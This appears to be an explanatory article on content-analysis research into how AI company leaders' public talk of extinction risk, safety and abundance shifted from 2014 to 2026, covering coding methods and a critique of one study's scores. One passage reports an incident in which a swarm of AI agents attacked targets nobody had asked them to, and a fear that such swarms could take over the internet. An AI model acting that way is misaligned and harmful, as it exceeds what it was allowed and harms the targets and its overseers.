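# Studies of how AI executives' language about risk and benefit has changed over time

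## What does it mean to code executives' language over time?

Since about 2015, the people who run the leading AI companies have publicly described their technology both as a danger to human survival and as a source of great wealth and better health. A small body of research tries to measure how the balance between these two descriptions has changed. It relies on content analysis, a method from communication research in which readers follow written rules to sort passages of text into defined categories, then count the passages in each. The research focuses on the chief executives and founders of the companies building the most capable systems, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

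Altman's statements show why it is useful to code executives' language over time. He once called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this line alongside other leaders' warnings. In September 2024 he published an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, about "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines that phrase word by word. Altman may have come to think extinction less likely, or he may have decided to talk about something else.

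Two quotations cannot settle that, or even establish that Altman's language changed, since anyone can pick two contrasting lines out of a decade of talks and essays. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* discusses a more recent blog post in which he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and points out that the post itself contains existential language. Finding out whether the balance between risk and benefit in his language has shifted requires a count, which involves a fair number of decisions.

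### From speeches to a trend line

Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on the method, defines content analysis as a technique for "making replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts of their use, as quoted in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*. Replicability is demanding because a second team with the same texts and rules should arrive at roughly the same numbers, so the first team has to write down each decision.

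The analyst first chooses the speakers, preferably by a rule, because a hand-picked list can bias the result. Pérez-Urbina chose 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, the managing partners of four big venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, the chief executive and technology chief of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who were included for their public influence. This group is wider than AI leaders alone, and the investors in it have never been accountable for a model's safety.

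Researchers next choose a corpus, the set of texts or transcripts to study. Pérez-Urbina accepted book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words published since 2017, and left out tweets and most spoken material. He found 32 texts and kept 14, two each from the seven authors who had engaged most with the subject. The rule is clear and anyone could reapply it, but it excluded Hassabis and Musk, who had published nothing eligible.

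*Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (Lacy, Watson and colleagues, 2015) recommends that researchers who collect texts by keyword test every search for recall (the share of relevant texts it finds) and precision (the share of what it finds that is relevant). It cites a search of *The New York Times* for the names of three African countries, which returned 7,454 stories, 91% of them mainly about something else. In a corpus that spans ten years, the bigger problem is probably that recall changes as vocabulary changes. A search for "superintelligence" will miss a speaker who has switched to another word for the same thing. Lacy and colleagues also warn that a margin of error makes no sense for a sample that wasn't drawn at random. Most collections of executives' remarks are not random samples, because there is no complete list of remarks to draw from.

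The analyst then chooses the unit to code, which can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Words are the quickest to code. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* counts mentions of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in OpenAI's statements of principles and finds 12 in the 2018 version and two in the 2026 one. But word counts don't capture stance, since "AI will not cause extinction" still counts as a mention of extinction. A single label for a whole document is too coarse for an essay that spends three pages on warnings and ten on promises. Pérez-Urbina chose to code sentences.

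A code is a category that a coder assigns to a passage, and the codebook is the set of rules for assigning codes. Three codes cover most of what matters here:

- Catastrophe language: statements that AI could cause extinction, loss of control or mass death.
- Safety language: statements about preventing harm from AI, by technical work, company policy or law.
- Abundance language: statements that AI will bring great gains in wealth, health or knowledge.

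An executive might say, "A machine smarter than us could end human civilisation, so we test every model before release, and if we get this right AI will cure most diseases within a generation." The first clause is catastrophe language, the second is safety language and the last is abundance language. If the codebook allows several codes per sentence, the count for each category goes up by one. If it allows only one, the coder needs a rule for picking the main point, and reasonable people will pick differently. A word-list search for "extinction" and "catastrophe" would miss the first clause, but "cure" may well be on the abundance list, in which case the sentence would be coded only as abundance.

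Other codebooks divide the same sentence differently. Pérez-Urbina's measures trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Under his weights, the promise of cures scores two points for technology, the testing scores another two if the coder reads it as a technical remedy, and the warning scores one point against. On that reading, the sentence favours technology four to one, although a third of it is about the end of civilisation. That is defensible for his purpose, but his scores cannot replace a count of catastrophe language.

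Once the codebook is written, two or more people code the same passages independently. Lacy and colleagues want at least one of them to have had no part in writing the codebook, because its author knows things that are not in it. The analyst then calculates intercoder reliability, which is how much the coders agree beyond what would be expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters a lot when a category is rare. Suppose catastrophe language appears in a tenth of sentences. Two coders who each marked a tenth of them at random would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly sentences that neither marked. If real coders agree on 90%, the corrected figure is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Lacy and colleagues ask for more than 0.8 outside exploratory work and would drop any category below 0.7. Pérez-Urbina, a sole author, reports no intercoder reliability check.

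Agreement between coders can also decline over time. When coding takes months, Lacy and colleagues recommend repeating the agreement test and checking each coder against their own earlier work. These checks are especially important in a study of change over time. If a coder reads the texts in date order and grows stricter about what counts as a catastrophe, the stricter coding will look like a decline in talk of catastrophe. Shuffling the texts before coding is an easy way to guard against this.

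Last, the analyst plots the trend, adjusting the counts for the amount of text. The rate is the number of coded passages per 1,000 words, so six coded sentences in a 2,000-word essay give a rate of three. Raw counts can easily mislead. OpenAI's mentions of AGI dropped from 12 to two, but the rate would be the same if the newer document were a sixth as long. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, the number of reports mentioning AI risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 28 to 643, while the share of reports doing so rose about fifteen-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%. The two increases differ only because the collection had grown.

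It also helps to plot opposing categories together. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz had crowd workers rate 30 years of news articles on AI as optimistic or pessimistic. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period. Both kinds multiplied after 2009 as coverage grew, so counting only the pessimistic articles would have made the coverage seem increasingly alarmed.

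### Who or what does the coding

In hand coding, people read every passage and apply the codebook, which is slow but lets them use context. With a word list, a program counts terms from a fixed dictionary. *Economic Surveillance using Corporate Text* (Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, 2024) tracks risk in companies' calls with investors by counting the sentences that contain "risk", "uncertainty" or one of their synonyms, 131 terms in all.

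In coding by language model, a system like ChatGPT reads and classifies the text instead of a person. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) had several models extract the arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews, and had two people check the output for thirty speakers. Critical discourse analysis is a close reading of how wording presents the world and supports or contests power, sometimes combined with counts. De, Lima and Zou (2026) used it on AI companies' safety documents in *What is Safety?*, and Pérez-Urbina combined it with his scores. The methods make different errors, so a trend found with one may not appear with another.

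### What can move the line

Suppose a study finds that an executive talks less about catastrophe and more about abundance over time. One explanation is that the executive now thinks disaster is less likely, perhaps after seeing safety research go better than expected.

An executive's message may also change while his beliefs stay the same. In August 2026, Altman said on a podcast that the industry had done a poor job of explaining AI's benefits to the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). An executive who thinks that has a reason to talk more about benefits, whatever he thinks about extinction. Conversely, Amodei explained in a 2024 essay, which *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes at length, that he had concentrated on risks partly to "maximize leverage" and partly because AI companies that dwell on benefits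 can sound like propagandists. By his own account, his earlier silence about abundance didn't mean he doubted it.

The choice of texts can create an apparent trend even when the speaker's language to each audience hasn't changed. A leader may give legislators the same warnings and investors the same forecasts as before, but speak to investors more often. The audience mix, or the share of texts addressed to each audience, then changes, and the average shifts towards forecasts. Separating texts by audience from the start partly guards against this. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public documents, separates texts for general readers from those for academic readers.

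That study also shows how a coding method can distort results. In OpenAI's early texts, "policy" was a technical term from reinforcement learning (training systems by reward) for the rule by which a system picks its actions. Later the word came to refer to governance. Counting "policy" as safety language would therefore include many early technical uses that had nothing to do with preventing harm, and so would understate any later growth in safety language. Results can be distorted in similar ways if a human coder's standards drift or if a company updates the language model used for coding halfway through a project.

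Changes in executives' beliefs, their messaging, the selection of texts, and the coding method can add up or cancel out, so a flat trend doesn't prove that nothing changed. Careful sampling and coding can reduce the effects of the last two, but they cannot separate a change in belief from a change in messaging, because both can produce the same words.

Belief change is a change in what a speaker privately thinks is likely or true, while repositioning is a change in what a speaker says in public without a matching change in belief. Repositioning can happen without any false statements. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Someone with that estimate could honestly give one speech about the danger and another about the cures AI could bring, and could shift from mostly the first kind to mostly the second without revising the estimate.

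A rate measures how much of a text a topic takes up. Hassan and colleagues assume that the time people give a topic reflects its importance, which is reasonable for an hour-long call in which analysts can press managers on awkward subjects. The assumption is weaker for an essay whose author chooses the subject and the audience. Pérez-Urbina warns that his scores are not "absolute or objective measures of an individual's beliefs", and that two texts by one author may differ because they were written for different occasions. Koçak and colleagues likewise say that they analyse expressed reasoning, which need not match private reasoning.

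Speakers' own explanations are limited evidence of whether their beliefs have changed. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* describes a recent reversal in what technology executives say about job losses and quotes the line "I'm delighted to be wrong about this". Taken at face value, the line means the speaker's beliefs changed, but someone who was only changing their public message would say the same thing.

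Few studies have applied these tools to the AI leaders themselves. Research on AI discourse at scale "remains relatively small", according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), and most of it concerns the press, the public or companies as a whole. *The Power of Inevitability* examines 44 texts but mixes OpenAI's own communications with journalists' coverage of the company. Pérez-Urbina comes closest to the question, with 14 pieces of long-form writing, but his corpus begins in 2017, after the first warnings. Koçak and colleagues analyze far more material, 1,943 separate conclusions, but all from one podcast, and they aimed to compare speakers with each other. No study in this group follows the same leaders from 2015 to the present across essays, testimony, interviews and investor calls.

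## What have AI leaders said about catastrophe and abundance since 2015?

The best-known early statements were warnings, and they began slightly before 2015. On 2 August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", after recommending *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On 24 October, in an unprepared reply that people still quote as his position on AI, he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably our "biggest existential threat", and compared building it to "summoning the demon". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was answering an audience question at the centenary of the university's aeronautics department.

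Altman's warning was more deliberate. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and before OpenAI existed, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the first half of a two-part essay, on his personal blog. He made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence near the top and spent most of the post arguing for it. He wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some unrelated goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

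In part 2, Altman called for regulation. He wanted governments to watch the groups making progress, require safeguards such as keeping development on computers with no network connection, and pay for safety research. In a few sentences on benefits near the end, he granted that AI "could solve a lot of the serious problems facing humanity" but thought this was "not the default case". He thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei). The full text is on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*.

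A few months later, Altman made the same point jokingly in an interview at a conference run by Airbnb. He said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, adds that Altman would have liked President Obama to commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research. A coder would have to mark the joke as catastrophe language, even though the audience probably laughed.

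Other technology executives disagreed from the start. The journalist Garrison Lovely has collected their statements on existential risk, up to December 2024, for his newsletter, Obsolete. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and compared people who held it to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes before there were planes. In 2018 Amazon's Jeff Bezos said the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped".

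### Warning and promise side by side in 2023

By 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Altman had a much larger audience. Lovely records that when Altman was asked for his worst case in a January question-and-answer session, he replied "Lights out for all of us". In February he set out the company's plans in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on its website. It opens with abundance, a "turbocharged" economy and new scientific knowledge. Further down, Altman wrote that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, but that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". He described the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside".

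On 22 May OpenAI published a shorter post about even more capable systems. In *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They promised a much more prosperous future if people managed the risk, and said the possibility of existential risk was a reason to act in advance.

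Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists them first among the notable signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* put the number of signatories at more than 350. The names displayed with the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders of xAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI and now heads Microsoft AI.

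This statement is difficult to include in word-frequency comparisons. The leaders signed an organisation's wording, so a corpus of texts they wrote themselves would leave it out. If an analyst includes it, one coded passage in 22 words gives a rate of about 45 per 1,000 words, as high as in an essay that mentions extinction in every sentence. The one-sentence format also leaves no room for benefits. Altman published a post that discussed both prosperity and danger, then signed this statement about extinction alone within eight days. The format is enough to explain the difference, without any change in his views.

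His emphasis changed again later that year. In May, he did not mention extinction when senators asked him about his worst fears. In one of his last interviews before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and that he expected "the best world ever". Lovely contrasts these remarks with the January one to show that Altman's message had changed. But Altman signed the extinction statement between the January remark and that interview, so his emphasis did not shift steadily in one direction even within 2023.

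Some statements from that year are hard to classify. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the television programme *60 Minutes* in April that the downside of AI was "that humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The correspondent then added in a voice-over that this meant control over disinformation and fake images. A coder would probably record Pichai's words as catastrophe language unless they trusted the voice-over.

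### Optimistic essays and continued warnings, 2024 and 2025

The two best-known optimistic essays came out within weeks of each other in 2024, both on personal websites and for general readers. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September. Lovely notes that Altman never mentions extinction in it and names only one risk, disruption to employment, which he plays down. In October Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 14,000 words on how good the world could become if AI went well. Lovely reads it as partly an answer to Amodei's reputation as a "doomer".

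Amodei's interviews also changed. In October 2023 he put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. When an interviewer asked for the number in November 2024, he declined, saying he had never liked the term "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of disaster. He wanted to measure risks in ways that would disturb economic progress as little as possible, because "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

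At a *New York Times* event that December, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". He said that many of the safety concerns he and others had raised would apply during the long period between AGI and superintelligence, rather than when AGI arrived. He still acknowledged the danger but placed it later, so anyone who searched only for passages about AGI would find reassurance.

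Lovely's entries stop there, and a reader who stopped with them would see something close to a slide from warning to promise. Early 2025 already spoils the pattern. Pillay (2025), in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, gathered what several leaders were saying around an international AI summit in Paris that February:

- Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%.
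- Amodei felt that nearly every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", between losing control by building too fast and letting authoritarian countries win by building too slowly.
- Hassabis thought the people leading the technology carried "probably too much" responsibility.
- Pichai, who two years earlier had spoken of humanity losing control, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

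They were all speaking at about the same time about the same technology. An average across them would describe none of them.

In June 2025 Altman published another essay on his personal blog, *The Gentle Singularity*. He forecast that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and said the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people really want) should be solved before superintelligence is spread widely. In a company post that November, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and asked whether to slow development in order to study systems that can improve themselves. In the same post, Rediff (2025) reported, OpenAI promised faster progress in healthcare, materials and drug development, and predicted that AI would make significant discoveries from 2028. The posts of 2023 had paired danger and promise in much the same way.

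### The reversals of 2026

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, was a warning, and it was longer than his optimistic essay of 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, put its length at 20,000 words. Amodei had shown it to journalists before publication. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, and quoted his line that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Judged by his two long essays alone, Amodei moved from promise in 2024 to warning in 2026, the reverse of the usual account.

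In the spring, the argument was mostly about jobs. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and in early 2026 Suleyman predicted that machines would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. By March, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, several AI chief executives were privately nervous about a public backlash but had not agreed on a more uplifting message. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively.

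In April, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said publicly that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry had to explain why AI would be good for people. Angelo (2026) reported this in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*, a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. A year earlier, Lehane had wanted companies to "really be straight up" about which workers might lose out.

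The softer language soon spread. Suleyman explained that he had said "tasks", which "does not mean jobs". Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained that "doomers" predicting the end of careers would cause a shortage of software engineers, as he thought similar predictions had caused a shortage of radiologists. Gizmodo compared these remarks with the same men's earlier ones, though the contrast is clearer for some than for others. Suleyman's earlier prediction was about tasks, so his clarification is fair, but few people who heard that machines would soon do most of a lawyer's tasks would have expected lawyers' jobs to be safe.

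In September, a researcher rather than a chief executive revived the debate about human extinction. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

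A few days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a 3,800-word essay calling for an AI slowdown. The date and length come from a *New York Times* report, as relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei began with the benefits, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". He then listed the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

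He gave two reasons for saying so now. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

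This differs sharply from "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Amodei says he changed his advice because the facts changed. He wrote that proposals to pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. His emphasis also moved from risk to benefit and back, while the odds he quotes stayed about the same. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", the top of the range he gave in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded differently.

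Karpf, a critic of Amodei's plan, acknowledged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both also described AI's benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, called this agreement between the two rivals rare and asked what they stood to gain from it.

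Six days after the UN meeting, OpenAI was due to present more than 20 launches at its developer conference in San Francisco. In April, Lehane had wanted the industry to talk more about benefits. Curi and Fried (2026) reported in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* that he now said a jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to "revisit past assumptions".

### Jobs and extinction moved separately

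Altman's remarks about job loss and those about extinction, most of them from Obsolete and Gizmodo, rarely changed together over the years. The softening in spring and the alarm in September look contradictory only if both subjects are treated as a single "risk".

| Year | On extinction or loss of control | On jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | "My job is to help people destroy jobs" |
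| 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" (January); signs the extinction statement (May); does not expect extinction (November) | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" |
| 2024 | No mention in *The Intelligence Age* | Most jobs will change "more slowly than most people think" |
| 2026 | "We could lose control of the future to AI" (September) | Fewer entry-level losses so far than he had expected (mid-year) |

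In 2024 he was reassuring about both jobs and control. In 2026 he was reassuring about jobs and alarmed about control within a few months. Amodei warned about job losses in May 2025, between his most optimistic essay and his longest pessimistic one. If researchers coded unemployment and extinction under a single heading, a fall in one could cancel a rise in the other, and 2026 might appear to show little change. They can avoid this by coding job loss separately from catastrophe language.

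The table also shows no steady trend in how leaders discussed either subject. Altman was already playing down job losses in 2024, well before the spring when journalists noticed the industry doing so.

By October, members of Congress were complaining that executives alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance, according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. The politicians she quotes had different objections. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wanted less alarm and had written to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, did not trust the executives to keep people safe, and objected that Altman was asking the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, thought the companies were failing to convince the public of AI's value.

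Their complaint describes something real, but OpenAI's 2023 posts and its November 2025 post had already mixed warnings of catastrophe with promises of abundance. By 2026, the audience was probably larger, and the systems could probably already do more damage.

Amodei sounded calmer in November. He opened his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he went further on policy than in September, outlining legislation with required risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Safety language and catastrophe language can therefore also diverge, with an executive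 asking for stricter rules while sounding less afraid.

### Leaders who never warned, and what quotations leave out

Several of the executives in Lovely's collection were never very alarmed, so their statements show no shift from alarm to optimism. Lovely began with the heads of the largest technology companies, a wider group than the AI leaders, because he thought the press had paid too little attention to their views. Zuckerberg was dismissive in 2016 and again in April 2024, when he said that nothing his company or others would work on in the next year came close to posing existential risks. Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", days after his chief technology officer had signed the extinction statement. Huang told *The New Yorker* that year that he had never once worried about the technology.

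Even these men's statements are more varied than their best-known lines. Four months before the WIRED interview, a television host asked Nadella about AI going "lights out for humanity", and he agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem". In the same profile in which Huang professed no worries, he also acted out a "doomsday" AI for an audience and insisted that no AI should learn without a human involved. Both men had been asked about danger. Their answers depend partly on the question, and a list of answers does not show how often they were asked.

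Lovely's compilation is good evidence of what particular people said and when. It shows that not every technology executive once warned of extinction, and that Altman and Amodei both sounded more hopeful by the end of 2024 than they had a year or two before. It cannot show how often anyone talked about catastrophe, because Lovely collected only remarks that bear on existential risk. If an executive raises extinction in five of 20 interviews one year and in ten of 100 interviews in a later year, the number of quotable warnings doubles, but the share of interviews containing one falls from 25% to 10%.

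Lovely had also taken a position before he compiled the list. He argued in the magazine *Jacobin* in January 2024 that Altman's tone changed as OpenAI neared profitability, and he reprints that passage among the quotations. He does include contrary evidence, such as a May 2023 account in which Altman already thought that regulating existing models would be a mistake, as he said that autumn. But striking lines are easier to remember and find than dull ones, so they are likely to be overrepresented in his list, as in any chronology assembled from famous essays and news stories. The list also has large gaps. Its entries for Altman jump from 2015 to January 2023, so they don't show how often, if ever, he warned about extinction in between.

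## Have executives' essays become more optimistic since ChatGPT?

In September 2025, Pérez-Urbina coded two pieces by each of seven technology executives and investors, sentence by sentence, and scored every piece for how much faith in technology its author expressed. Five of the seven scored higher in their later piece, and he concluded that enthusiasm had grown since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

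The scores rose, but they are weak evidence of a change since ChatGPT, because only Google's Sundar Pichai and the investor Vinod Khosla have one piece from before the launch and one from after. Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and the investor Marc Andreessen published both of their pieces after the launch, and Hemant Taneja, another investor, published both of his before it.

### How the scores work

Pérez-Urbina wanted to trace what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the way to solve complex social problems. He used 12 codes to mark expressions of it, grouped under four attitudes. "Tech goggles" means seeing social problems mainly as technical ones, and "solutionism" means rushing to fix a narrow version of a problem. "Techno-chauvinism" means assuming that technology is better than other approaches, and the "cult of technology" means believing in its almost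 magical powers. Ten more codes cover how an author responds to a concern about AI, such as admitting it, proposing a remedy or dismissing it.

Every coded sentence earns one or two points, either for the doctrine (PRO) or against it (ANTI).

| | Two points | One point |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | Promising a near-utopian future; crediting technology with near-magical power; calling it the main driver of progress or always the answer; devaluing other approaches; assuming a problem has a single definition; proposing a technical remedy for a concern; dismissing or minimising a concern | Putting efficiency first; framing a social issue as a technical one; claiming superior outcomes or objectivity; focusing on narrow fixes; urging fast rollout; mentioning a concern as someone else's; justifying, refuting, deflecting or reframing a concern |
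| ANTI | Contradicting a two-point belief; proposing a non-technical remedy | Contradicting a one-point belief; admitting a risk in one's own voice |

He gave two points to the beliefs he considered central and to the more forceful responses. He accepts that these weights are subjective but argues that equal weights would be just as subjective and harder to justify. That is reasonable, but another analyst could weight the same coded sentences differently and get different scores.

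He then divides the points by the length of the text, so that PRO and ANTI are both points per 1,000 words, and combines them in two ways:

- Adherence = PRO − ANTI
- Balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI ÷ (PRO + ANTI)

For example, a 2,000-word text might contain ten sentences promising utopia, worth 20 points in total, and ten admitting a risk, worth 10 in total. Per 1,000 words, that gives a PRO of 10 and an ANTI of 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33, so a third of the weighted material goes against the doctrine. Balance ranges from 0, when everything points one way, to 0.5, when the two sides are equal.

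He needs both numbers because very different texts can have the same adherence. A text with a PRO of 40 and an ANTI of 35 also has an adherence of 5, but its author argues both sides on nearly every page.

### What the scores showed

The average piece had an adherence of about 13, which he calls moderately in favour of the doctrine. Scores varied widely, from roughly −23 to 55, with a standard deviation of about 22. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* scored highest, and a speech Amodei gave in November 2023 scored lowest.

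Pérez-Urbina gives both scores for the pairs by Altman, Pichai and Khosla, so PRO and ANTI can be calculated from them. If balance is *b*, the smaller part is *b* times the total and the larger is (1 − *b*) times the total, so the gap between them is (1 − 2*b*) times the total. The total for *The Intelligence Age* is therefore 55.15 ÷ (1 − 0.18), or about 67 points per 1,000 words, of which about 61 are PRO and 6 are ANTI. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

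| Piece | Adherence | Balance | PRO | ANTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, newspaper article, July 2024 | 9.51 | 0.30 | 17 | 7 |
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | 55.15 | 0.09 | 61 | 6 |
| Pichai, newspaper article, January 2020 | −6.35 | 0.43 | 20 | 26 |
| Pichai, summit speech, February 2025 | 28.83 | 0.18 | 37 | 8 |
| Khosla, blog post, September 2017 | −0.94 | 0.49 | 15 to 46 | 16 to 47 |
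| Khosla, essay, September 2024 | 32.38 | 0.26 | 50 | 18 |

Altman's and Pichai's essays both became much more optimistic, but in different ways. Altman's ANTI score hardly changed, so nearly all of his increase comes from added enthusiasm. Pichai's ANTI score fell by about two-thirds while his PRO score nearly doubled. Promises seem to have replaced warnings in Pichai's essays, whereas Altman seems to have added promises while keeping about the same small amount of caution. Khosla's essays don't show whether promises replaced warnings, because his 2017 piece was so evenly balanced that rounding leaves a very wide range of possible values.

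The two most common expressions of the doctrine in the 14 pieces were the near-utopian future and technology as the driver of progress, and ten pieces contained both. Authors almost never contradicted the doctrine outright, so most of the ANTI points came from how they responded to concerns.

Pérez-Urbina found that in 13 of the 14 pieces, the author admitted a risk and then managed it, justified it or explained it away. The exception was Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which admits no risks. Pérez-Urbina calls the pairing of an admitted risk with a technical remedy "particularly insidious", because repeating it makes more technology look like the natural answer to the harm technology does.

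He may be right about some of these texts, but the count doesn't establish it. Most writers who raise a problem go on to say what should be done about it, and a paper by an AI safety researcher often consists mainly of a risk followed by a technical remedy. Without a comparison group of other writers, it is hard to know whether 13 out of 14 is unusual. The pattern appears in both the 2017 piece and the 2025 one, so it can't be part of any change since ChatGPT.

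### Could five rises out of seven be chance?

If nothing had changed, and each author's later piece was equally likely to score higher or lower than the earlier one, at least five of the seven authors' scores would rise about 23% of the time by chance. Seven scores can rise or fall in 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Exactly five rise in 21 of these, six rise in seven and all seven rise in one, for a total of 29.

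That test is generous because it counts only rises, and five falls out of seven would presumably have been a finding too. The probability that at least five authors would move in the same direction by chance, up or down, is 45%. Even at least six rises would happen by chance about 6% of the time. With so few authors, only a unanimous result would have been hard to attribute to chance.

Looking only at the most relevant executives still doesn't show a clear rise in optimism. Of the four who run AI companies, Altman, Amodei and Pichai became more optimistic and Suleyman became less so. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least three of the four would rise 31% of the time. Pichai and Khosla, the only two with pieces from both before and after ChatGPT's launch, both became more optimistic, which would happen by chance one time in four.

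Pérez-Urbina's other claim about timing is that stances became polarised. The six pieces he cites, which have the four highest scores and the two lowest, all date from late 2023 or after, which is somewhat better evidence. If scores were unrelated to dates, there would be only about a 7% chance that all six came from the ten pieces, out of 14, published after ChatGPT. But he presumably chose those six after seeing the scores. Four of them are also by people with no earlier piece in the corpus, so the data can't show whether Andreessen, for example, was just as combative in 2018.

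The same arithmetic weakens some of his supporting evidence. He notes that four of the five pieces with the most utopian promises came after the launch, as did four of the top five for brushing concerns aside and three of the top five for justifying them. But ten of the 14 pieces came after the launch, so five pieces picked at random would include between three and four post-launch pieces on average, which is close to his counts. All of the top five for solutionism came after the launch, but that would happen by chance about 13% of the time, and he looked at several such lists, which makes it more likely that at least one would turn out this way.

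He also points out that 18 of the 19 people on his original list did not sign the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety-first view dominant at the time. Yet at least five of those 18 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman and Microsoft's Kevin Scott) signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two months later, so they evidently opposed a pause without dismissing the danger.

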